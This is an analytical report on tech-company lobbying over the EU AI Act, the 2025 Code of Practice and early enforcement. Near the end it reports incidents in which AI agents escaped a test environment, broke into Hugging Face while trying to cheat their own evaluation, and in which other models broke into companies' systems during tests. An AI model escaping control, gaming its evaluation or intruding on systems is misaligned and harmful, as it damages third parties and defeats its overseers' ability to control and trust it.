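France, Germany and Italy wrote the non-paper of November 2023, but companies had already been arguing for more than a year that the AI Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Evidence of who argued this and to whom comes from the EU's register of lobbyists, officials' meeting logs, and position papers that governments released under freedom of information laws.

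Campaign groups collected most of this evidence. The fullest account of the American companies' lobbying is *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023 by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. The group concluded, before the final text was known, that large technology companies had undermined the Act. Its counts and the documents it obtained are more useful than that conclusion.

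### Money and meetings

Technology companies and their associations declared lobbying budgets of €97 million a year in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. The total had reached €151 million by October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl calculated the latest total by adding up what companies enter in the EU register. TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025) puts the number of organisations at 733. Meta spends the most, at €10 million, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025).

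LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) finds that the 23 biggest technology lobbies declare a total of €73 million. This newer figure is lower only because it excludes organisations with budgets below €1 million.

These totals cover lobbying on every EU law, so they don't show how much companies spent on the AI Act. In 2021 and 2022, the same companies were also lobbying on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate large online platforms. Companies also report their own spending, and LobbyControl complains that the register contains a lot of inaccurate data.

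Meeting logs say more about the AI Act itself, because they usually give the subject. Corporate Europe Observatory counted these meetings on AI in 2023:

| | All meetings | With industry | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Senior Commission officials** | 97 | 84 | 12 |
| **Members of the European Parliament, to 12 October** | 277 | 185 | About one in ten |

The first row is the source of a widely repeated claim that 86% of senior officials' meetings on AI were with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory used the figure again in December, in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*. Three months later, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gave the share for 2023 as 78%, without a count or an explanation.

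The later figure may cover the whole year. For that to explain the difference, senior officials would have had to hold at least 11 more meetings with people outside industry in the last weeks of 2023, after only 13 in all the earlier months. That is possible, since the negotiations were nearly over, but the group may also have changed its definition of industry. By either figure, companies and their associations had more than three-quarters of the meetings.

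Lobbying in Brussels is normally somewhat one-sided, but it seems to have been more so on AI than on most subjects. LobbyControl cites a count by the news outlet Table.Media in which non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had 22% of meetings with commissioners' staff under the Commission that took office in 2019. In 2023, civil society had 12% of meetings on AI. The two counts may use different definitions.

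The imbalance has continued under the current Commission. NGOs took part in 16% of its meetings, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026). Andersen's *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (2026) cites a Financial Times count of meetings with EU decision-makers since the 2024 election, in which Google had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any European company.

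Access did not reliably get companies what they wanted. Members of the Parliament held 225 of their 277 meetings before the June 2023 vote. The busiest month was March, when the American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. The Parliament then adopted the text these companies liked least.

Corporate Europe Observatory still counts that text as a success for the lobbyists, because it left out a March proposal by the Parliament's two lead negotiators to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (王 [Wang], 2025), a Peking University undergraduate thesis on how the EU settled its rules for general-purpose AI, counts it as a failure, comparing it with the Council's less strict position of December 2022.

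### What the large American companies asked for

Few companies wanted no law at all. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 organisations' responses to a 2020 consultation in which the European Commission asked how important six kinds of mandatory requirement were, including good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 4.18 for business, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for NGOs. Technology companies did not differ clearly from other businesses. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger AI industries.

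A company can call human oversight important in a questionnaire without giving anything up, and the consultation took place before anyone had proposed rules for general-purpose models. The arguments over those rules were mostly about which company should be responsible for meeting them.

OpenAI wanted the EU's rules to fall on companies that put a model to a risky use. In a white paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, an earlier language model, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. TIME magazine later published the paper. In March 2023, Microsoft told the European Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology," according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained.

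Google objected to the high-risk requirements in the 2022 French draft. Wang reports that the company was willing to keep technical documentation and inform its customers. But in a July 2022 paper, Google said that developers would find it difficult or even impossible to meet the requirements on transparency, human oversight and data governance. Trade associations from several countries made similar objections. In late September, the Council postponed the detailed duties until the Commission could adapt them.

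Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, the summary of a report from February 2023, attributes this delay to lobbying. The order of events supports that, but Wang adds that postponing the decision also helped governments avoid a deadlock among themselves. In November, 23 companies and research organisations, including Microsoft, asked the Council to go further and delete its separate section on general-purpose AI, but the Council refused.

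In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that the rules were not negotiable, and Altman withdrew the threat within days. Three weeks after the threat, the Parliament adopted its duties for all foundation models. Threatening to leave is an open use of structural power, and this threat was not very believable because OpenAI needed European customers.

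By the autumn, most of the large companies had accepted some rules for models and were arguing about the details. Microsoft agreed to provide documentation and set up a compliance management system. It wanted the law to drop its references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the summary of copyrighted training data, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome." They also objected to reporting on the environmental effects of their models.

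In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft asked negotiators to regulate only the most capable models, and according to Wang it suggested a computing threshold to identify them. The press first reported on 17 October that negotiators were considering a tier for very capable models, so Microsoft evidently knew about talks that were closed to the public. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier, comparing the plan to inspecting how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car.

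Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set out the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council side by side. Negotiators use a similar table, with a fourth column for the agreed text. In its version, Meta filled that column with its own wording for dozens of provisions. This is close to what Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy, since an official who already agreed with Meta could copy the text. Few rights groups had the staff to produce anything similar.

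The American government also sought weaker rules. In August 2023 it sent European officials suggested edits, one of which said the experts who check foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Cédric O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. That year he told a technology conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation," even if Europe and the United States ended up with different rules. In 2023 he became a founding adviser to Mistral AI, a Paris start-up. Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer and put him in charge of EU relations. He now called the proposed model rules "counterproductive", and in October he told the news site Sifted that the AI Act could kill the company.

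Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from owning shares in technology companies and from lobbying his former colleagues in the French government, but that the lobbying ban did not cover the EU institutions. The group also says that his Mistral shares have reportedly earned him €23 million and that French senators criticised the conflict of interest.

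His position changed when his job did, but the French government also changed its position. Its draft of spring 2022 had added duties for general-purpose systems, but by late 2023 the government was leading the opposition to those duties. In between, ChatGPT had made American companies the leaders of a new industry, and France had gained a company that might compete with them.

In late June 2023, two weeks after the Parliament's vote, executives of about 150 European companies signed an open letter against the model rules. O organised it with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founder of the investment firm La Famiglia. The letter warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and of a widening productivity gap with the United States. Many of the signatories would be customers of model-makers, so one might have expected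 them to support the Parliament's text, which would have given them more information about the models they bought.

Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had only 22 employees, but within about three months it met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department in charge of digital policy. The Commission already knew that Europe was behind. In its briefing for a meeting with Mistral, quoted by Wang, it noted that 73% of foundation models came from the United States and 15% from China, and called this dependence a risk.

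The company also attended a dinner with President Macron at the Élysée Palace. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. Campaigners often cite this remark, but Polu did not say in it that the announcement concerned the AI Act. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on a French government committee on generative AI, alongside representatives of Google and Meta.

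In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had even better documented access. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had said before June 2023 that the company did no lobbying. From June to November, it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August, Andrulis attended a cabinet retreat, where he met the entire government. Papers that LobbyControl obtained show Aleph Alpha asking the government to regulate applications of AI rather than the models.

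French, German and Italian ministers met technology companies in October to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Afterwards, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI." At a Council meeting on 9 November, the three governments announced their opposition to binding model rules, and they circulated the non-paper later that month.

The companies' requests came first, so the claim that they influenced the governments passes Collier's hoop test. The wording is weaker evidence, because we can't tell from it where the governments got their argument. The non-paper's main argument closely matches what Aleph Alpha was asking for that autumn, but it matches Microsoft's statement of March 2023 and the reasoning behind the Commission's first proposal just as closely.

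Both start-ups denied that they were trying to escape regulation. Mensch wrote in November 2023 that the planned rules would harm Europe's young AI industry, and that Mistral only wanted rules that did not favour established companies, none of which were European. Aleph Alpha said it wanted regulation to work and to support responsible AI research in Europe. These replies are consistent with the companies' request to regulate uses, but a law that covered only uses would have placed no duties on developing models, the work that made both companies valuable.

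Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called it "fine", citing "significant improvements on the finish line."

In February 2024, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. The technology journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the Act had seen the American companies lobby less towards the end, and he asked whether the deal was already being prepared then. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The investment alone is poor evidence that it had, because Microsoft had little reason to spend effort on an argument that two European start-ups were already making to their own governments, whether or not it had an agreement with either.

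### Groups that wanted stricter model rules

Rights groups wanted broader duties than the Parliament had offered. Sarah Chander of the European Digital Rights network complained that even the June text covered foundation models only to a limited extent. After the December deal, the European consumer organisation BEUC said the law did not protect consumers well enough.

These groups were also campaigning on other issues, including police use of face recognition. More than a hundred organisations signed a statement against a clause that let companies decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk category posed no significant risk. The Parliament's legal service also criticised the plan, yet negotiators kept a version of it. Business therefore won on this clause even though the negotiators knew that experts opposed it.

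Organisations concerned with the most advanced AI had somewhat different aims. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had asked the EU since 2021 to cover general-purpose systems. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed duties that would grow stricter with a model's capabilities. It estimated that about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would fall into the top tier. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the focus on existential risk helped large companies by drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The final law looks closer to the safety organisations' proposals than to those of the rights groups, since its risk duties apply only to the most powerful models.

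Authors, musicians and publishers also lobbied. Reuters reported in April 2023 that 42 German associations and unions representing more than 140,000 authors and performers had called for stricter rules and named ChatGPT as a threat to their members' copyright. Unlike most rights groups, creators and large media companies had a direct financial interest in one clause.

### Which requests succeeded

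| Request | Who made it | Final Act of 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulate uses, not models** | OpenAI, Microsoft, Aleph Alpha, Mistral | All general-purpose models have some duties | Refused |
| **Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default** | Google, OpenAI | Separate chapter, with lighter duties for most models | Granted |
| **Limit strict duties to the most capable models** | Microsoft, Mistral, The Future Society | Risk duties for systemic-risk models only | Granted |
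| **Have no special tier for advanced models** | Google | The Act has one | Refused |
| **Remove independent experts** | Microsoft | Companies can test their own models, but the Commission can appoint outside experts | Mostly granted |
| **Drop the copyright summary** | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Summary of all training content | Refused |
| **Drop or narrow environmental reporting** | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Energy use goes in the technical file | Mostly granted |
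| **Exempt open-source models** | Google | Exempt from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk | Partly granted |
| **Exempt models not on the market** | Microsoft | Research and development before release is exempt | Mostly granted |
| **Limit transparency rules to images, audio and video** | Microsoft | Rules also cover text and chatbots | Refused |
| **Put full risk duties on all foundation models** | Rights groups | Only systemic-risk models have them | Mostly refused |
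| **Disclose copyrighted training material** | Creators | Public summary | Mostly granted |

The copyright summary is the companies' clearest defeat. Three of the largest technology firms asked negotiators to drop it, and Mensch also opposed disclosure of training data, but the final duty was wider than the Parliament's version. Here the companies faced another organised industry with its own lawyers and long-standing contacts in national governments. They did much better on independent testing and the environmental duties, where nobody with comparable resources had a financial interest. This fits the statistical finding that business does best when it has no organised opponent, an explanation that does not depend on how much attention voters were paying.

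If lobbying weakened any requirement, it was most likely the one for independent testing. Microsoft, an association of software companies and the American government all asked for weaker requirements before the deal, and the final law lets providers test their own models. But negotiators may have allowed this because methods for outside audits were still unfinished.

The match is least informative about corporate influence in the case of the two tiers, because people on every side had requested them. Microsoft wanted to limit the strict duties to a few models, and so did The Future Society, the Spanish government and, by the autumn, the Parliament's own negotiators.

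### Did small European firms matter more than American giants?

Wang argues that they did. The American companies lobbied heavily until June 2023, and the Parliament's text became stricter anyway. Mistral and Aleph Alpha then began lobbying, and within six months the duties had shrunk. Wang compares three explanations for the difference in outcome.

The first explanation is that the start-ups had access to their own governments that American companies lacked. Wang finds support for this in the dinner with Macron and Aleph Alpha's meetings with ministers. The second is that the start-ups used different arguments or tactics, which Wang rejects. Large and small companies both warned that strict rules would hurt European competitiveness, and both combined private meetings with public statements. The third is that governments found the start-ups more believable because they were European and competed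 with the American companies. Wang considers this likely but has only indirect evidence, since no document shows how officials judged one company's information against another's.

Wang found few public records of American companies lobbying national governments directly, but companies may have held many meetings that left no public record, which seriously weakens the comparison. Papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government show that Google, Microsoft and Meta were sending detailed proposals to member states during the trilogue. American companies therefore also lobbied national governments directly, even if they dined with presidents less often.

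The negotiations had also reached a different stage. Before June, companies were trying to persuade a Parliament with hundreds of members. In November, opposition from three large governments could hold up the whole law. Time was running out because Spain's turn as chair of the Council would end in December and the next European elections were in June 2024. Anyone with influence over the French or German government had more power in those weeks than at any earlier point, so the start-ups' success may owe as much to timing as to their nationality.

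Some late changes also went against the companies. According to Wang, a compromise text of 20 November set the threshold for the strictest duties at 10^26 operations, which probably no model on the market had reached. In December the negotiators lowered it to 10^25, which brought GPT-4 under those duties. If the start-ups and their governments had controlled the outcome, the threshold would more likely have stayed at 10^26.

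In a larger project, researchers at four universities examined 100 news stories about the AI Act trilogues and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025 for signs of corporate influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they found 249 cases that fit 27 known patterns of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests. Disputed interpretations of privacy, copyright and competition law were among the most common, as were claims that regulation stifles innovation. Some cases involved former policymakers who went to work for AI companies, as O did.

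The 249 cases describe what companies did and do not measure whether it worked. A company that says regulation stifles innovation fits a pattern of capture even if the claim is true or legislators ignore it. The researchers took their cases from news stories, so they would have missed lobbying that no journalist discovered, which could be most of the lobbying in quiet politics.

### Missing records

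The Council has no full public log of lobbyists' meetings with the ministers and diplomats who negotiate there. Each national government follows its own disclosure rules. LobbyControl's investigation uncovered Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings, but neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor Wang gives a comparable count for Mistral's meetings with French ministers. Italy signed the non-paper too, but almost nothing in these accounts shows which companies spoke to its government.

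The Parliament's log is also incomplete. For most of 2023, only members with a leading role on a law had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and the log rarely shows what anyone said. Wang acknowledges that missing documents leave gaps in the thesis's account of how the start-ups influenced the decision. The gaps are largest in the weeks before 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy settled their common position.

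## The Code of Practice and enforcement, 2024 to 2026

Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify how providers of systemic-risk models should test them, how often to repeat the tests or how much risk is acceptable, although those choices determine most of the cost of compliance. The legislators left these choices to a Code of Practice and made the AI Office responsible for organising its drafting.

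EU lawmakers left the details to a code of practice because testing methods change within months, an EU law takes years to amend, and formal European standards for general-purpose AI models did not yet exist. Postponing the details probably also made the December 2023 deal on the AI Act easier to reach, because France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code and the Parliament had wanted legal duties.

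The Code is voluntary. It adds no obligations to those in the Act, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a guide by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states at the start of its safety and security chapter. The drafters could not remove a legal duty, but they could raise or lower the cost of meeting it.

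### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the Code from September 2024, as Euronews (2025) reported. They led four working groups and included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Culpepper expects business to sit on committees like this, as it did on the Dutch Peters Committee, but no company drafted the Code. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the groups as led by "members of civil society" and warns that the Code could impose unnecessary and even dangerous rules.

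About 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. *Coded for Privileged Access*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in April 2025, gives the most detailed account of what they could do. It draws on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous.

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, were on the reported list of invitees, as was Mistral. Everyone else attended large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted for one another's, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings, they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources told the campaigners that officials sometimes sidestepped controversial questions, even when those questions had enough votes.

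Voting on questions favours groups that can coordinate, and smaller organisations found coordinating difficult. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest. Others stayed because they feared the text would get worse without them, even though their presence made the consultation look more balanced than they thought it was.

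There was a case for meeting the providers separately, since they know how companies test models and would have to implement the Code. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Other participants did heavily outnumber developers, but developers could question the chairs directly, whereas a rights group's question had to reach the top ten.

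The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. Such summaries can matter when hundreds of organisations write in. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties could compromise the consultants' independence but are not automatically a conflict of interest.

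The Commission and the AI Office had not replied to the campaigners' questions when the report came out. In June the groups were still complaining that they had received no answer, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that they took their complaint about the consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

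Access narrowed further near the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that a few leading American companies had seen the latest text while other participants had not. Nemitz was well placed to hear of this, having recently retired as a senior Commission official. Oueslati worked for The Future Society, which had lobbied for stricter rules on AI models. Their article provides no documents to support the claim.

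### Discrimination and copyright in the drafts

The first draft of the Code appeared in November 2024 and the second in December. The second draft treated large-scale, illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, which every signatory would have to look for and reduce. Google and Microsoft sent national governments papers that asked, in identical words, for it to be moved to a list of optional risks. In the third draft, of March 2025, it was on the optional list. Signatories would have to consider it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

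The companies' request came before the change and matched it exactly, so the claim that they caused it passes Collier's hoop test. The two companies' identical wording is evidence that they coordinated or copied from the same trade association, but not that the chairs copied from either of them. The chairs also had a legal reason to make the change, because the Act limits systemic risk to dangers that come from the most advanced capabilities, and even a small, old model can discriminate.

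The third draft also weakened protections for creators. The second draft had asked companies to carry out copyright checks on datasets they obtained from others. The third asked them only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets. It replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Google and Microsoft had argued that the earlier measures would make them prove their innocence. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped numerical performance indicators, and in it the chairs told participants not to expect them back.

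Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from these changes that the industry had weakened the Code. That was a fair description in April, but the chairs then revised the text again. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the third draft with the final version of 10 July, lists changes in both directions:

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 | Effect on companies |
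|---|---|---|---|
| **Pirate websites** | Reasonable efforts not to collect their content | Firm promise, but only for sites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers | Stricter wording |
| **Output that infringes copyright** | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards | Stricter |
| **Protection against theft of the model** | A fixed minimum, set by the research organisation RAND | A goal that each company sets and justifies | Looser |
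| **Public summaries of safety reports** | Expected for each model | Not needed for models as safe as an earlier one | Looser |
| **Records of serious incidents** | Keep for three years | Keep for five years | Stricter |

The copyright chapter became firmer overall, but the final version has no measure on datasets that companies obtain from others. Earlier drafts had first required companies to check these datasets, then only to make reasonable efforts to do so. A company can therefore promise to keep its own software away from pirate sites without committing to anything under the Code about datasets that others collected from those sites.

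The final Code partly restored discrimination as a risk for companies to consider. Signatories must list the risks that could be systemic, working from five types, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) confirms that risks to fundamental rights are one of them. They then analyse the list and decide which risks are systemic. Four risks are treated as systemic from the start, so every signatory must assess them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A company can still conclude that discrimination is irrelevant to its model, but it must first consider the question and explain its reasoning to the AI Office.

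The final Code is strictest on outside testing, an area where companies had lobbied successfully in 2023. An appendix asks signatories to use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own testing, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody suitable. Both exceptions could prove broad. Even so, the Code, which is voluntary and was written after the law, restored something close to what Microsoft had asked legislators to remove.

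### How the safety chapter works

A signatory first writes a framework for managing systemic risks. The signatory divides each risk into levels, usually by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards needed at each level. For example, a company might set one level for models that can help an amateur repeat a known cyberattack and a higher one for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. The signatory must also estimate when its models will reach the next level.

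Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, and compares the result with its own criteria. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It sends the AI Office a report before the release. After a serious incident, it must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

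The company sets the levels and decides whether its model has reached them. The AI Office sees the full framework and can object, but the public may see only a summary with parts removed. This is "board room" politics in Gormley's table, because specialists at the company and the AI Office can settle what counts as an acceptable risk, and hardly anyone else will know about any disagreement.

### American pressure and the signatures

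The American government became involved while the experts were still drafting the Code. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that European regulation could kill AI, and the White House threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. It also pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory.

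That letter came a month after the third draft, so it cannot have caused the draft's concessions, though the threats made in February could have. But the Commission had its own reasons to want lighter rules, since its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had made competitiveness the theme of her second term. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promised in Paris that the Code would not create "any extra burden." After the April letter, the copyright chapter became stricter, and the model rules took effect on schedule in August 2025.

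Companies could refuse to sign the Code, which gave them a form of leverage they did not have over the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials came to measure success by whether large American companies signed, so companies could demand changes by threatening not to. The threat has limits, because a company that does not sign must still obey the Act, and proving compliance can take more work than following the Code.

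A day after the code's publication, Google and Meta had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google and OpenAI then signed, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the one on copyright. Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

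Early in 2025, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and the later concessions evidently did not satisfy it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed despite the stricter wording on copyright. If the chairs softened the third draft to collect signatures, they may have conceded more than they needed to.

American pressure continued after the signatures. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay a very big price. The first fine under the AI Act could bring a similar response, and officials will know that when they decide whether to propose one.

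### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

Executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also sought relief, asking in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission first ruled out any pause, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it.

The Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026 and the amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply six days later. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems such as software that sorts job applications, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives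 the same dates.

The amendments did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the date from which the Commission could enforce them. The original Act had already given providers of models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The amendments also expanded the AI Office's responsibilities to include supervising many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model.

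The high-risk rules were postponed rather than the model rules. A simple version of Culpepper's theory would predict the opposite, because voters can understand a rule about software that rejects job applicants much more easily than a rule about evaluating models. But the high-risk rules apply to thousands of European businesses, while the model rules apply mainly to a few dozen developers, many of them American. The technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, which gave governments a respectable reason to wait. And relaxing the model rules during a dispute with Washington might have looked like giving in.

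One part of the Omnibus does fit the theory. The law gave businesses 16 more months to comply with the rules on hiring software, but it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026. That ban is easy to understand, and few companies would want to oppose it in public.

### Enforcement and the break-in at Hugging Face

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint others to test it, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines, including for false or incomplete answers. Before ordering changes, the Commission normally discusses the problem with the company, which can offer commitments that then become binding.

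Officials did not plan a sudden change of approach. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice" and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August." Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

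The AI Office has few people for the work. Soares reports that it employs 145, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Other counts of the safety staff differ slightly. Stan (2026) gives 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Virkkunen told the Parliament that there were more than 40 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Together, the compliance and safety teams have about two officials for each of the first 30 companies they wrote to.

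Less than two weeks before the powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic then said that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both firms had told the Commission before they told the public, according to Foo (2026), and officials said they would see whether they needed to follow up.

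On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Accounts differ on whether the two companies behind the incidents received requests. Wright says the office reportedly wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cornelißen says the requests went mainly to companies with which the office had no informal contact, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

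These first requests are weak evidence that the Hugging Face incident changed enforcement. The law had fixed the starting date two years earlier, and a new regulator would probably have begun by asking every company for its documents anyway. The requests also included questions about copyright, which had nothing to do with escaped agents.

The Commission's language changed as more incidents became public. In late July an official told Soares of a "constructive dialogue" with providers. On 11 September, the day researchers described an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on a software library, a journalist at the Commission's daily briefing asked about the incidents. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

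In October the Commission's questions became more specific. Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's summary in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the office had asked providers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss models that escape control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

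A Commission spokesperson has since confirmed asking the two companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the questions: how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are much better evidence of an effect than the August requests because they are about the incidents themselves. But by early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine, order or recall against a model provider.

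In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other campaigning organisations ask for evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, the organisations also want officials to be able to check those declarations. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, responded to the scrutiny by arguing instead for safety standards led by industry. This fits Culpepper's view that business has the most freedom when rules are informal and the public pays little attention.

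### Whether companies did better after the law had passed

Drafting the Code drew less public attention than passing the Act, but the process was more open. Outsiders had depended on leaks during the trilogue, whereas the Code's chairs published three drafts and hundreds of organisations could respond. Schattschneider's crowd therefore included many more specialists, but it was smaller in another sense because no elected parliament debated the text, and voters would have had to know how the second draft differed from the third to notice that anything had changed.

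Companies did best where nobody with resources opposed them. No large interest group campaigned for the RAND security standard, and it became optional. Writers and publishers had lawyers, and won back some of the firm wording on copyright, though not the checks on third-party datasets. Rights groups had fewer staff, but eight current and former members of the Parliament supported them and wrote to Virkkunen about the optional list. The groups got a partial reversal. This matches the statistical studies, where organised opposition matters more reliably than media coverage.

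Outside testing is the exception, since no comparable industry gained from it. The most likely explanation is that the chairs were experts and did not have to rely on companies to tell them what was possible. If so, low public attention was not enough for business to win, because business lacked deference from the people writing the rules, which is one of the other conditions in Culpepper's account.

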